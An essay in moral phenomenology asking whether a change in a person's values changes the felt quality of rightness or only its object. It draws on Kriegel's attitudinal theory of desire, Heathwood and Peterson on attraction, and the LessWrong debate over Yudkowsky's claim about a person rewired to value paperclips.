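# When values change, does the feeling of rightness change or only its object?

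## What can change in experience when a person's values change?

Moral phenomenology is the study of what moral experience is like, such as what it is like to feel indignant at cruelty or bound by a promise. One puzzle in this area concerns people whose values change. A woman who thought religion a waste of time converts, and soon cares more about keeping the sabbath than about her job. Before her conversion, she already felt that some things were right, such as repaying her debts. Now keeping the sabbath feels right to her too. She may have gained a new kind of feeling, or the feeling she already had about debts may now have a new object. The same puzzle arises for stranger changes, including the imaginary case of a person reprogrammed to want nothing but paperclips.

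In *Moral Phenomenology*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel lists three aspects of mental states that philosophers of mind study. A fear of a dog has all three. Its *content* is what the fear is about, in this case the dog. Its *functional role* is how it relates to its causes and effects. For example, growling tends to bring the fear on, and the fear tends to make a person back away. Its *phenomenal character* is what it is like to be in that state. A full description of what a frightened man is afraid of and what he will do next could still leave out how the fear feels to him.

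A *quale* (plural qualia) is one particular felt quality. A mouthful of coffee has a bitter taste, a warmth and a smell. The bitterness is one quale, while the phenomenal character of the experience is everything about how the mouthful feels. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. An adult may enjoy the bitterness that makes a child spit coffee out, though nobody knows whether they taste the same bitterness.

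An *attitude* is the way a state relates a person to its content. Kriegel, in *Reductive Representationalism and Emotional Phenomenology*, imagines two friends who meet a dog. One feels affection for it and the other is afraid. Both experiences are about the dog, yet they feel quite different, so the attitude seems to contribute to how they feel. Some philosophers reply that the frightened friend's experience also presents the dog as dangerous, which would mean that the contents differ too. *Felt rightness* is the experience of an act or outcome seeming right or called for, though it is an open question whether there is such an experience.

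### Wanting, valuing and judging right

People use the word "want" for several states that can occur separately. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, retells a story by the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man has worked indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart the man goes to see him. He chose freely, so in one sense he must have wanted the visit more than the walk, but in another sense he did not want it at all. Heathwood concludes that "want" is ambiguous. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, and he wants most whatever he would choose. In the sense that Heathwood calls genuine attraction, he wants what appeals to him, and he can freely do things that do not appeal to him at all.

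To judge an act right is to accept a claim about it, and a person can do so without feeling anything. In another of Heathwood's cases, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza. One lies and says he is full because he thinks that is the right and selfless thing to do. He still craves the slice all evening but never wishes he had chosen differently.

Valuing is harder to define. A person who values generosity not only agrees that it is a virtue but cares about it, and it bothers him when he falls short. Heathwood allows for people whose feelings and ideals have grown together in this way. Such a person would feel guilty if he took the slice, and would also find it somewhat less appealing. People also commonly want things they don't value. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave cigarettes nearly all day and be grateful when the craving goes.

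A change of values can therefore begin in one of these states while the others stay the same. The convert may judge for years that she ought to keep the sabbath before the idea appeals to her.

It is unclear whether she would feel that first change. Kriegel takes it as uncontroversial that moral emotions such as indignation and guilt have a phenomenal character, and he counts conscious moral desires and decisions as clear cases too. Moral judgement is more contentious, because some philosophers doubt that a judgement itself feels like anything, as opposed to the emotion or inner speech that comes with it. For example, someone can tick a box to agree that genocide is wrong without feeling the indignation they may feel about it at other times. If the sceptics are right, a new moral opinion changes experience only through the emotions and images it brings.

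### Does wanting feel like anything?

According to the most widely held theory of desire, the action-based theory, feelings are not part of what makes a state a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. Until she does, she will feel an urge to make it, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it. On this theory, only her disposition to get tea makes her state a desire, and the urge, the pleasure and the recurring thoughts usually accompany it.

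The philosopher Michael Smith and others hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The definition mentions belief because a disposition to do something is not always a desire to do it. A woman who stutters, for example, is disposed to stutter but does not want to. A person can also have a desire without acting on it, as when someone wants a mango, has none in the house, and is not willing to go out to the shop.

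A disposition has no feel of its own. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, compares it with the fragility of a glass, which can produce sharp pieces without itself being sharp. Likewise, a disposition to get tea could produce felt urges without itself feeling like anything. If desires are only dispositions to act, then all of a person's desires could change without anything in her experience having to change. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, so on his theory even a creature that could neither move nor feel might have them.

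This picture leaves out the appeal that a thing has for the person who wants it. In a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Heathwood discusses, a man is in a peculiar state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off. He has the disposition, but nothing in the story gives the radios any appeal for him, and it would be odd to say that he wants them on in the way that Nora wants tea.

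Ruth Chang argues in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* that ordinary desires involve a felt attraction. She sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel while walking down the street, just because it appeals to her. The attraction does not depend on believing that the thing is good. Chang describes a diabetic who feels drawn to a piece of chocolate cake although he knows that he dislikes chocolate and that one bite would kill him. Huckleberry Finn wants to help Jim escape from slavery, though his upbringing has left him unable even to suspect that he has a reason to.

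Chang also separates these desires from bare urges. On her account, hunger is a feeling that is not about anything, whereas her attraction is an attitude towards turning a cartwheel. Such a state has both a feel and an object, so we can ask whether the feel could stay while the object changed.

Peterson describes attraction as an experience of being drawn, sometimes faintly and sometimes overwhelmingly. He illustrates this with Theodore Dreiser's novel *Sister Carrie*, whose heroine walks through a Chicago department store longing for the slippers and ribbons and "feeling the drag of desire". The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that there is no distinct feeling here, only a family of anticipatory emotions. Someone who wants her candidate to win, for example, feels nervous, then delighted at the thought of victory, then despairing at the thought of defeat. Another philosopher, Michael Tye,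 accepts that strong desires tug at us but suggests that the tug is nothing more than a set of sensory experiences.

If Prinz is right, wanting has no single feel that could survive a change of object, only a mixture of feelings, perhaps in different proportions each time. Peterson responds with the example of an alcoholic who feels drawn to a drink but feels no delight at the thought of it. This suggests that wanting doesn't require delight, but the draw could still consist of a dry mouth and general restlessness, and introspection may not be precise enough to settle the question.

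Peterson takes another objection more seriously than Prinz's. Many philosophers hold that a desire is the abstract state of having *something or other* inside one that plays the role of moving one to act. They can accept that this something has a feel but deny that the desire does. Peterson replies that the desire is whatever plays the role, so if that has a feel, the desire has it too. For a person whose values have changed, it hardly matters which account is right, because on either one she can ask whether the feeling is the same as before.

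Peterson's bolder claim, that every desire active at a given moment feels like attraction, is harder to accept. He cannot see what else would get the limbs moving. But Gosling's man visits his acquaintance even though, by his own account, the visit has no appeal for him. Peterson would presumably say that the man wanted to do his duty, as he says of someone who goes out to a school meeting on a cold night. He also allows that attraction can be too faint to notice, but he says this of weak or mundane desires, and here the unnoticed desire is the one the man acts on. It seems at least as likely that people do their duty because of some other feeling, or without any feeling.

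The two camps disagree less than they seem to about dormant desires. A mother wants her children to be healthy even when she is thinking about something else, and Peterson agrees that this standing desire has no feel. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, take an intermediate position, on which desiring something means being disposed to *feel* attracted to it or averse to its absence. On their view, a change of values is a change in what a person is disposed to feel and when, and questions about the quality of a feeling apply only to the moments when she has it. One can accept that such feelings exist and still attribute their role in justifying action to their function. Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, doubts that this role depends on how attraction feels rather than on what it does.

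### Retargeting, reversal and replacement

"Her values changed" can describe different events. In *retargeting*, a feeling that a person already has comes to respond to a new object. For example, a football supporter moves from Leeds to Turin, and after some years a Torino goal gives him the lift that only a Leeds goal used to give. In *reversal*, something that attracted a person comes to repel them, or the other way round. A smoker who used to be attracted by the smell of tobacco now feels sick when he smells it. *Replacement* is more radical, because a different system takes over the evaluating. Suppose a surgeon could remove the parts of a woman's brain that make things attractive or repellent to her and install parts built like an octopus's. She might still seek food and avoid injury.

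Peterson argues that octopus desire and human desire may be different psychological kinds because the two nervous systems are so unlike, even though both desires produce action. If so, when a person's wants are replaced, the fact that the new wants play the same functional role as the old ones is poor evidence that they feel the same. It is better evidence in the supporter's case, where the same brain systems presumably keep working and only the trigger has changed.

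The same change in values can involve both reversal, where the feeling about an object changes, and retargeting, where an existing feeling takes a new object. When the hunter turns against hunting, his attitude to it reverses. But the disgust he now feels may be the same disgust he has always felt at cruelty to dogs, and if so, it has also been retargeted. His behaviour can't show whether it has, since he would put away his rifle in either case.

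### What "the same experience" means

The convert's valuing of her sabbath may have a new phenomenal character, something she had never felt before. It may instead have the old character and a new object, in which case she would find no difference between the old and new feelings if she could set aside what each is about. Or part of the experience may have stayed the same while part changed. Mixed changes like this are common enough outside morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) cites the philosopher Susanna Siegel's example of someone who learns to recognise pine trees. The forest has the same greens and browns as before, but the pines now feel familiar.

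The experience of the forest has changed as a whole, though its colours have not. The word "same" can apply to the whole experience or to a component of it, and this ambiguity can make a dispute about changed values look deeper than it is. Kriegel defines phenomenal character as the *totality* of a conscious state's phenomenal properties. By that standard, changing a single element produces a new phenomenal character, so if thinking about the sabbath feels even slightly different from thinking about debts, the convert's experience is new. That conclusion is true, but it follows easily from the definition and leaves open whether the element of felt rightness, if there is one, has changed as well.

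Isolating that element may be difficult. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, distinguished the "pieces" of an experience, which one can imagine removing without changing what kind of experience it is, from its "moments", which one cannot. Guilt has at least two moments, distress and the recognition that one has done wrong, and without either it would no longer be guilt. The former hunter might feel guilty about a deer he shot at twenty, as he once felt guilty about lying to his mother. The recognition concerns a different act in each case. The distress might be exactly alike in both, or the recognition might change how it feels. Heathwood's remarks about attraction give a similar reason for caution. He grants that wanting with attraction feels different from merely being set to act, but he denies that the difference is a feeling added to an otherwise identical state. For him the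 affective part belongs to the relation between the person and what she wants, so it may not be possible to separate it from the debts and attach it to the sabbath.

Experiences can also be alike without sharing parts. A scarlet coat is red, and whatever is red is coloured. Philosophers call the more general quality a *determinable* and the more specific one a *determinate*, so red is a determinate of coloured and a determinable for scarlet. Scarlet is not redness plus a further ingredient, since nobody could take the redness out of the coat and keep the rest of its scarlet. Still, a scarlet coat and a crimson one are alike in being red and differ in shade, while a scarlet coat and a navy one are alike only in being coloured.

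Two feelings may share a general quality but differ in their specific character, just as two coats can both have a colour without having the same one. The convert's feelings about the sabbath and about debts might both be pleasant, and both be feelings of being called upon to do something, but one might be solemn and the other brisk. Someone who notices only that both are pleasant will report that only the object has changed, while someone who attends to the solemnity will report a new experience. They don't disagree until they specify how similar two feelings must be to count as the same. Evidence that two feelings share a valence shows, by itself, only that they are alike in that general respect.

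## Would someone reprogrammed to want paperclips feel that making them is right?

Suppose a surgeon rewired a woman's brain so that she cared only about how many paperclips there are. She would presumably feel something when she made them. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this feeling would differ from the feeling of doing right. He describes it as the feeling of doing what leads to paperclips. Several readers disputed this in the comments.

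The claim takes up only a few sentences of the essay, which is mainly about what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky begins with three people who find a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, while Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. In his view, "fair" here refers to the rule of dividing equally, which gives the same answer whatever Zaire thinks. When people disagree about fairness, they may share a rule but misapply it or have a fact wrong, such as how many pies there are. They may also be using "fair" for different rules, in which case they simply want different things.

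The woman who wants paperclips now evaluates things by a different standard, without having made a slip or got a fact wrong. A commenter suggests it might be easier to get someone to make paperclips by convincing her that they are conscious and feel astronomical amounts of pleasure, or by giving her a false memory of God telling her to make them. A woman deceived like this would presumably feel that making paperclips was right, just as she might feel that feeding hungry children was right, because she would think she was making billions of creatures happy. Yudkowsky can accept that, because the deceived woman has made "a different guess about what's right". He denies only that the rewired woman would feel she was doing right on such a guess.

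### From elegant proofs to paperclips

Yudkowsky argues from a simpler feeling, the joy he gets from an unusually neat mathematical proof. For example, to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each come to 101, or 5,050 in all. Many people find this elegant. Yudkowsky imagines rewiring a brain so that the sense of elegance comes on when the words of a proof contain a lot of vowels. His argument has roughly these steps:

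1. Some circuitry in the brain produces the feeling of elegance in response to certain features of proofs, such as being surprisingly short.
2. The feeling is therefore about those features. If Sarah feels that a proof is elegant, her feeling is true when the proof has them. Tricking her brain into producing the feeling would not make a clumsy proof elegant.
3. If someone rewired her brain to respond to vowels, the same proofs would be elegant as before, but her feeling would now be about vowels.
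4. If all the brain activity connected with the feeling were about vowels, it would also stop feeling like elegance. It would feel, in Yudkowsky's word, "vowelly".
5. The feeling that an act is right works in the same way. It responds to things such as life, knowledge, friendship and fairness, which Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake.
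6. So if someone rewired a person's motivation to respond to paperclips, acting on it would no longer feel like doing right.

The first three steps concern the content of the feeling and are fairly easy to accept. The fourth concerns its phenomenal character and doesn't follow from the others. If an electrician rewires a smoke alarm to respond to steam, it makes the same noise as before, but the noise now indicates steam. If the feeling of elegance is like that noise, a proof full of vowels would give Sarah the same thrill she used to get from elegant proofs.

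Yudkowsky doubts that the vowel case is even conceivable, and he says only that the change of feeling should seem "intuitively plausible". Whether the feeling changes depends largely on his condition that *all* the associated brain activity is about vowels. When Sarah enjoys the proof about the hundred numbers, she sees a long addition shrink to one multiplication, and she may be surprised. None of that happens when she counts vowels, so her experience as a whole would be different, though the joy might be the same. People feel joy at football results and good weather, so joy doesn't seem to depend on thinking about proofs.

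Yudkowsky also explains why a change of feeling might be hard to imagine even if it would happen. Reading an exact description of what the brain does when someone sees blue would not make anything look blue. Similarly, someone could read a complete account of what their sense of rightness responds to and still wonder whether the acts that fit it are really right, the kind of question the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. If Yudkowsky is correct, our inability to imagine a vowelly feeling is poor evidence that there couldn't be one. But by the same reasoning, we can't tell from a description of a vowel-counting circuit that its feeling would be new.

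### What would the surgeon have to change?

The first response to the paperclip claim was "how do you know?" A commenter then said it would depend on what the surgeon reprogrammed. Another agreed, and added that anyone able to reprogram brains could probably give the new motive its own quale, but could also choose not to.

In the most detailed defence of the claim, a commenter assumes that the surgeon changes only what is necessary to switch an existing person's motivation to paperclips. She can still observe her own motives as well as before. The commenter predicts that wanting paperclips will have its own qualia, simpler than the old ones. Thinking about justice involved doubts and many competing considerations, whereas paperclips are easy to count. The new motive will also not match her memories of the old ones, assuming she remembers them accurately. The commenter compares the mismatch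 to remembering a grey forest landscape while looking at a flat red and green fractal. Both are visual experiences, but they have little else in common.

The prediction about simplicity is plausible, at least for her reasoning. A woman who discovers that a colleague is stealing may lie awake wondering whether to report him, because she is fond of him and he has children to support. After the operation she need only ask which choice will lead to more paperclips. That could still be hard to answer, since a factory might produce more in the end than working by hand, but she would only be deciding how to reach her goal.

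Simpler reasoning alone wouldn't necessarily make her conclusion feel different. Some ordinary moral decisions are simple too. Nobody needs to think for long before pulling a toddler out of a pond, and doing so presumably feels at least as right as reporting a colleague after a month of worry.

The assumption that the surgeon makes the smallest change may even count against the commenter's conclusion. Suppose the human brain has a mechanism that produces the feeling of rightness whenever other parts of the brain classify an act as honest or kind. The surgeon could then leave the mechanism alone and connect it to whatever recognises paperclips. That would be much less work than building a new motive, and the feeling would probably survive. The commenter seems to imagine human motivation as one elaborate structure that a person can partly observe, so that making her want paperclips means replacing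 the structure. Only facts about the brain could show which picture is closer to the truth. Another commenter similarly complained that the reply explained how one might reprogram someone but gave little support to its claim about how it would feel.

### The captain and the device

A commenter who expects the feeling to stay the same tells a story about a ship. An assembly below deck decides where the ship should go, and the captain steers but can't find out directly what the assembly wants. The assembly sends her fresh apples when she heads towards buried treasure and rotten ones when she heads away from it. For other purposes, such as refuelling or avoiding reefs, it sends her excellent or tedious films. One day the assembly loses interest in treasure and decides to visit ports instead. It could start sending her fresh apples whenever she steers for a port. If someone asked the captain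 what had happened, she might say, perhaps wrongly, that the treasure had moved to the ports.

The captain stands for the conscious person, the assembly for the rest of her mind, and the apples for a feeling such as rightness. The commenter reports that what they morally value has varied more over their life than what rightness feels like, and says the same about status. For example, a boy may feel he has risen in status when he is picked for the school team, and get the same feeling from a promotion at forty.

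The story shows how a feeling could outlast the goal it used to reward. But the assembly has more than one kind of reward, and the captain would have noticed at once if it had sent films for the ports. The operation might also change the captain herself, for example her sense of taste, and then the same apples could taste different to her.

Apples also differ from feelings in another way. The captain can enjoy an apple without thinking about where she is steering, but if Heathwood is right, attraction may not be separable from its object. If felt rightness is similar, the assembly has no separate feeling that it could attach to one goal and then to another, as it could with a basket of apples.

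Another commenter proposes a device that would stimulate whatever part of the brain produces the feeling of rightness, with a strength that depended on the device's estimate of how full of paperclips the universe is. A woman with this implant might feel a surge of moral satisfaction on hearing that a new paperclip factory had opened. The commenter calls this "a very peculiar kind of wireheading" (stimulating the brain's reward system directly). On reflection, she would realise that her sense of rightness had changed. But the commenter doesn't think that its quale, the way it feels, would have to change, any more than it does when someone becomes aware of a group's suffering.

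There is little reason to think the feeling is new in this case, because the device does the counting and the part of her brain that produces felt rightness does what it always did. It is less clear that she would value paperclips. At first she might regard the surges as an embarrassing side effect of the implant and carry on with her life. Or she might pursue the surges for their own sake, in which case she could try to make the device overcount paperclips, which would not satisfy someone who cared about the paperclips themselves.

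Yudkowsky could therefore reply that the device leaves most of her old motivation in place, whereas he was discussing a person whose motivation really is about paperclips. This reply would weaken with time. After years of moral satisfaction at the sight of paperclips, she might come to care about them and refuse to have the implant removed, and the satisfaction would still come from the same part of her brain.

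### A shared signal or a new evaluator

Whether Yudkowsky's argument works depends on how much of the brain's evaluating system the surgeon changes. Neither he nor the commenters draw the distinction quite as follows, though some commenters come close.

Many considerations might feed into one common signal. Noticing that an act would keep a promise or spare someone pain sets the signal off, and then the act feels right and the person is inclined to do it. In a case of retargeting, the surgeon disconnects the old triggers and connects paperclips in their place. Yudkowsky's first three steps still hold, because the signal now has a new content. But they don't support the fourth, so his argument fails here. The same circuitry still produces the feeling, and it moves her to act in the same way as before.

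Alternatively, the surgeon might replace the parts of her brain that evaluate acts with parts that predict the number of paperclips and steer her towards whatever increases it. Paperclips then couldn't trigger the old signal, because it would be gone. If how valuing feels depends on how a brain evaluates things, and the new parts work differently enough, the argument holds. Some other feeling might take over the role of felt rightness, but we would have no more reason to expect it to feel like rightness than to expect an octopus's wants to feel like ours. Yudkowsky compares the difference between our experiences and those of an imaginary machine built to make paperclips, if it had experiences at all, to the difference between sight and sound.

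A commenter speculates that the two sides were imagining different operations. Yudkowsky might have been thinking of changing a person's whole motivation, and his critics of changing only a much narrower part that deals with morality. If her whole motivation changed, the woman would also lose her appetite for good food and her wish to be near her friends. One reply says she would have "taste, but not tastiness". Fish would still taste more like steak than like chocolate, but she would eat only to stay alive and make more paperclips. Her life would then feel very different, whether or not the feeling of rightness changed.

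Another commenter in the same exchange makes a point that favours a common signal. Chocolate tastes good, the commenter says, because the brain registers its taste and then produces a "good taste" response. If moral evaluation also has two stages, the surgeon could change what the brain classifies as right without changing the response. The woman would then have the same feeling of rightness as before, but about paperclips.

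Two commenters looked for a common signal in their own experience and reached opposite conclusions. One, who agrees with Yudkowsky, says that a bruised apple and a five-dollar apple at an airport are both bad buys but feel bad in different ways, and that choosing apples to suit a roommate feels different again. This commenter finds no general feeling of "I should do this" and sees no reason why paperclips should feel like a nice dinner. The other notices a positive emotion first and then identifies it as the feeling of doing right, and often has it even when giving to a charity without being convinced that the charity is good. This second commenter expects that counting paperclips after the operation would feel just like doing what is right.

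These reports may be compatible. Seeing a bruise and seeing a price tag are different experiences even if both include the same disapproval, and the shopper may not have separated that feeling from the rest. The charity example is more informative because the donor has the feeling without the conviction that usually goes with it, as we would expect if different things can trigger the same signal. But the donor may half believe that the charity does some good, and one person's introspection is weak evidence about how brains in general evaluate things.

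The apple buyer also expects people to notice their real goals, so a woman who wanted paperclips would think "this makes paperclips" rather than "this makes people happy". The commenter Alicorn gives a counterexample. When Alicorn was short of iron, it felt like wanting ice, and Alicorn made up reasons for wanting the ice without noticing any need for iron. One reply is that such cases involve low-level failures, and that people tend to work out what is going on in the end. That is reasonable, but working out that a craving comes from a lack of iron may not change how the craving feels.

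### What connects a computation to a feeling?

Even if we knew exactly what the surgeon had done and had a complete wiring diagram of the woman's brain, we would need a further assumption to conclude anything about how she felt. To conclude that a new evaluator would bring a new feeling, we would have to assume that a large enough difference in how a brain evaluates things affects experience. The conclusion that a common signal would keep its feel requires a different assumption, that the feel depends on the signal and its effects and not on what triggers it.

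In the comments, a defender of the claim suggests that the major theories of mind supply what is missing. Physicalism is the view that everything mental is physical. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the kind of state it is. The commenter says that anyone who thinks an account of the rewiring has no bearing on the feeling would more or less have to reject both.

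Physicalists can accept the rewiring and still deny that the feeling changes. They usually hold that experience cannot differ unless something physical differs too. That doesn't imply that every physical change alters experience, which is very implausible, since brain cells die and form new connections all day without our feeling it.

Functionalism gives the defender more help, because a state's role includes its causes. The feeling of rightness used to come from keeping promises and now comes from making paperclips. If every typical cause counts, the feeling's role has changed, and a functionalist might expect the way it feels to change as well. But by that standard, a man who once got ill from oysters and now feels queasy when he sees them would have a new kind of queasiness. It seems more likely that he has the same kind with a new cause. A functionalist can allow for this by counting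 only the causes and effects nearest to the state, such as the signals that reach it from elsewhere in the brain. So whether functionalism implies that the feeling changes in the paperclip case depends on which causes and effects count.

Another commenter thinks this is a physical question, because whether the feeling changes depends on how the brain implements its decisions. The commenter doesn't know enough neurology to be confident about the answer and thinks the essay would have been better without the claim.

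The claim is easy to remove because the rest of the essay does not depend on it. The best-known part of the essay is Yudkowsky's view that moral judgement is "logic all the way down", and critics could attack this without mentioning feelings. In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Wei Dai objected that moral reasoning has no equivalent of a mathematical proof, so people can always answer one moral argument with another. In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argued that logic needs starting points, and that the preference for life and consciousness over paperclips comes from the biology of social animals like us. Either could be right about morality whether or not the rewired woman would have a new feeling.

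Pigliucci makes a more relevant point in a footnote, where he rejects the idea that consciousness is a type of computation. He says that its supporters on LessWrong have no particularly good reason to believe it, and argues that accepting it means not taking consciousness seriously as a biological phenomenon. If he is right, what a brain computes about vowels doesn't by itself determine how anything feels, and Yudkowsky's fourth step needs other support.

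A biological view might lead to similar conclusions about the two operations, though Pigliucci doesn't discuss them. If the surgeon changed only the triggers, the same living tissue would be active in the same way, so the feeling would presumably stay the same. If the surgeon installed an evaluator made of very different tissue, the feeling might change even if the evaluator performed the same computation.

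Some philosophers hold that how an experience feels depends on what it represents. They would expect the feeling to change even if the surgeon left the common signal alone, because a signal that used to represent an act as fair could not feel quite the same once it represented a full box of paperclips.

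## Does the feel of valuing come from the attitude or from what is valued?

Ana has promised to drive her elderly neighbour, Mr Costa, to the hospital on Friday. On Monday the thought of keeping her promise appeals to her. On Tuesday a surgeon alters her motivation, and by Wednesday the thought of leaving him on his doorstep appeals to her instead. She has no other plans for Friday and no grudge against him. Breaking the promise attracts her for its own sake, as keeping it used to.

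If keeping the promise now repels Ana, her feeling about keeping it has reversed, and nobody would expect being repelled to feel like being drawn. It is harder to say whether Monday's pull towards keeping the promise felt the same as Wednesday's pull towards breaking it. Her attitude is the same on both days, since each time she wants something, but the content is different, since she wants different things. If the feel of the pull comes from the attitude, it would presumably be the same on both days. If it comes from the content, it could differ, though Ana's two desires would have part of their content in common if, as some philosophers think, the content of a desire includes the goodness of what the person wants.

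### Wanting as a way of presenting something as good

According to Kriegel's *attitudinal theory*, the evaluative feel of a desire lies in the attitude. His blog post *Conative Phenomenology* gives the example of wanting ice cream. The desire presents the ice cream as good in some sense, but the person just wants the ice cream and doesn't want it to be good. He therefore writes that her desire "presents-as-good" the ice cream, with hyphens to show that the goodness belongs to how the desire presents its object. He thinks belief is related to truth in the same way. Someone who believes it is raining takes this to be true, but her belief is about the rain, not about truth.

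Kriegel means goodness in a very general sense. Shepherd's *Kriegel on the phenomenology of action* quotes a passage from *The Varieties of Consciousness* in which Kriegel includes moral and aesthetic goodness, what is good for a particular person, and what is good only as a means. So Ana's desire on Monday presents driving Mr Costa as good, and her desire on Wednesday presents leaving him behind as good. In another post, *Emotional Phenomenology*, Kriegel counts this presenting-as-good as part of a desire's phenomenal character. If he is right, something Ana felt on Monday remains on Wednesday, with a new object.

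Kriegel thinks content also contributes to phenomenal character, so the rest of Ana's experience may differ. On Monday she pictures the old man settling into the passenger seat, and on Wednesday she pictures him looking at his watch.

His theory also implies this only if her new state is a desire. If the surgeon had merely made her stay indoors on Fridays, so that she was like the man who turns on every radio he sees, the theory would not imply that she still had the feeling.

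Kriegel begins his case for putting the evaluation in the attitude with the friend who is afraid of the dog. He thinks that danger is the reason for her fear and determines whether the fear is appropriate, but isn't part of its content. If she feared the dog's dangerousness, he objects, she would be afraid of a property, which can't bite her and which it makes no sense to run away from. This is a good objection to the claim that people fear danger itself. It works less clearly against the claim that people fear dogs that look dangerous to them, since a man can admire a car that looks fast to him without admiring speed.

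Kriegel's better argument is about *entertaining* a thought, which means having it in mind without accepting or rejecting it. Before the operation, Ana could have read a story in which leaving an old man on his doorstep was a good thing to do, and entertained that idea without feeling drawn to do it. Wanting to leave him involves a commitment to its being good, and having goodness in the content of her thought is not enough to give her that commitment. Kriegel adds that infants and animals have desires although they lack the concept of goodness. But a baby can see red without having the concept of red, so perhaps its desire for milk can represent the milk as good without the concept of goodness.

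Even someone who accepts that a thing is good or bad may not feel it, as when a person ticks a box to agree that genocide is wrong. Dewalque (2017), in an article also called *Emotional Phenomenology*, concludes from such cold-blooded judgements that judging cannot account for the evaluative side of emotions. He locates that side in a distinct emotional attitude.

### Do decisions feel right?

The attitudinal theory also includes something closer to felt rightness. In *Understanding conative phenomenology* (2013), Kriegel considers a person who gives a dollar to a beggar. We naturally call her act right and the resulting situation, in which the beggar has the dollar, good. He argues that desires aim at good situations and decisions at right actions. Suppose Ana decides to ignore the doorbell. Her decision presents-as-right ignoring it, just as a decision to answer it would have presented-as-right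 answering it.

Ana might say she has decided to do something wrong. Kriegel would reply that she means wrong by some standard other than that of her own decision.

If every decision has this feel, however trivial, then it is probably not what people mean when they say that keeping a promise feels right. In a comment on *Conative Phenomenology*, Josh Weisberg says that he eats Cheerios every Saturday out of habit, and would have had corn flakes if that box had been easier to grab. Kriegel was unsure how to respond, but leaned towards saying that even this decision presents taking the Cheerios as the best thing to do, all things considered.

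Shepherd accepts Kriegel's account of desire but doubts that intending to do something presents it as good or right. He suggests that an intention presents an act as *to be done*, as a command does, without any evaluation. Ana's intention to ignore the doorbell would then feel like a command she gives herself. That feel would also belong to the attitude, so she could have the same feel when she intends a different act.

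Valuing a promise seems to involve caring about it as well as wanting to keep it. Kriegel considers whether emotions have a distinctive feel that presents their objects as important. Someone who is angry that the subway is two minutes late, when he has nowhere to be, seems to be treating something trivial as important. In *Emotional Phenomenology* Kriegel says he could not decide whether emotions have this feel. Perhaps they only draw attention to things, and the attention makes the things seem important. If there is such a feel, Ana could have had it about keeping her promise on Monday and about breaking it on Wednesday.

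### Goodness as part of the content

*What is the attitude of desire?* (2024) defends the rival *content view*. Both sides accept the guise of the good, the thesis that when a person wants something, it appears good to her in some respect, but they disagree about how it appears good. On the content view, the content of Ana's desire on Wednesday is that leaving Mr Costa is good, and the attitude presents that content as true. On the attitudinal theory, the content is only that she leaves him, and the attitude presents it as good.

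So far the content view makes desire sound like belief, because a person who believes that leaving him is good also takes that to be true. Grzankowski's *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire* distinguishes two ways to develop the idea that desires are evaluations. A desire might be a belief that something is good, or it might be more like seeing it as good. McCormack (2023) uses "perceptualism" for views on which desires represent things as good in a way analogous to perception.

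The comparison with perception helps the content view. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, leaving Mr Costa could look good to Ana on Wednesday while she still believes she ought to drive him, and the cake could look good to Chang's diabetic, who is drawn to it against his better judgement. A defender of the content view could also compare Dewalque's cold-blooded judgement to reading that a stick is bent without looking at the stick.

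*What is the attitude of desire?* bases its main objection to the attitudinal theory on how desires feel. The way a desire feels seems closely related to how good its object appears. For example, as Ana feels a stronger pull towards the doorstep plan, the plan may appear better to her. Defenders of the theory, who place the goodness in the attitude, could deny this relationship, but that is implausible. Otherwise, they have to explain it by adding something new to their account of what minds contain, and the paper argues that they have little independent reason to add it.

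This relationship may be easier to explain on the content view, because many philosophers already connect the feel of perception with its content. On their view, one wall can look brighter than another because the experience represents it as brighter. Bain's *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness* discusses a similar account of pain, on which an unpleasant pain represents a condition of the body as bad for the person. On this account, one injury can hurt more than another because the experience represents it as worse. Likewise, a stronger pull toward an act could be one that represents the act as better.

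Kriegel can accept the relationship, since on his theory presenting-as-good is already part of how a desire feels. He can then argue on independent grounds that attitudes affect feel. A person who believes that there is whisky at the party and a person who wants there to be some have the same thing in mind, but if both states feel like anything, they feel different. Kriegel also suggests that watching rain might feel different from remembering rain that looked exactly the same, because perception presents the rain as present and memory presents it as past.

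This makes the attitudinal theory look less like a device for explaining only desire. But Kriegel suggests the point about memory without arguing for it. A defender of the content view would also say that the person who wants whisky represents its being there as good, so the contents differ after all. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about emotions, and Grzankowski's *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?* describes the content view as dominant and the attitude view as newer.

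### Where the two views agree about Ana

On the attitudinal theory, the feel of valuing comes from the attitude itself, and the content of the attitude doesn't include goodness. On the content view, the feel comes from representing the thing valued as good. Both views allow the feel to stay the same when its object changes. If a woman reading a menu decides she wants the fish instead of the soup, the fish can now feel like the right choice in the same way the soup did.

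On the attitudinal theory, Ana's desire on Monday presents-as-good driving Mr Costa, and her desire on Wednesday presents-as-good leaving him. On the content view, her first desire represents driving him as good, and her second represents leaving him as good. The content as a whole is new on Wednesday, but it still includes goodness, and the attitude still presents it as true.

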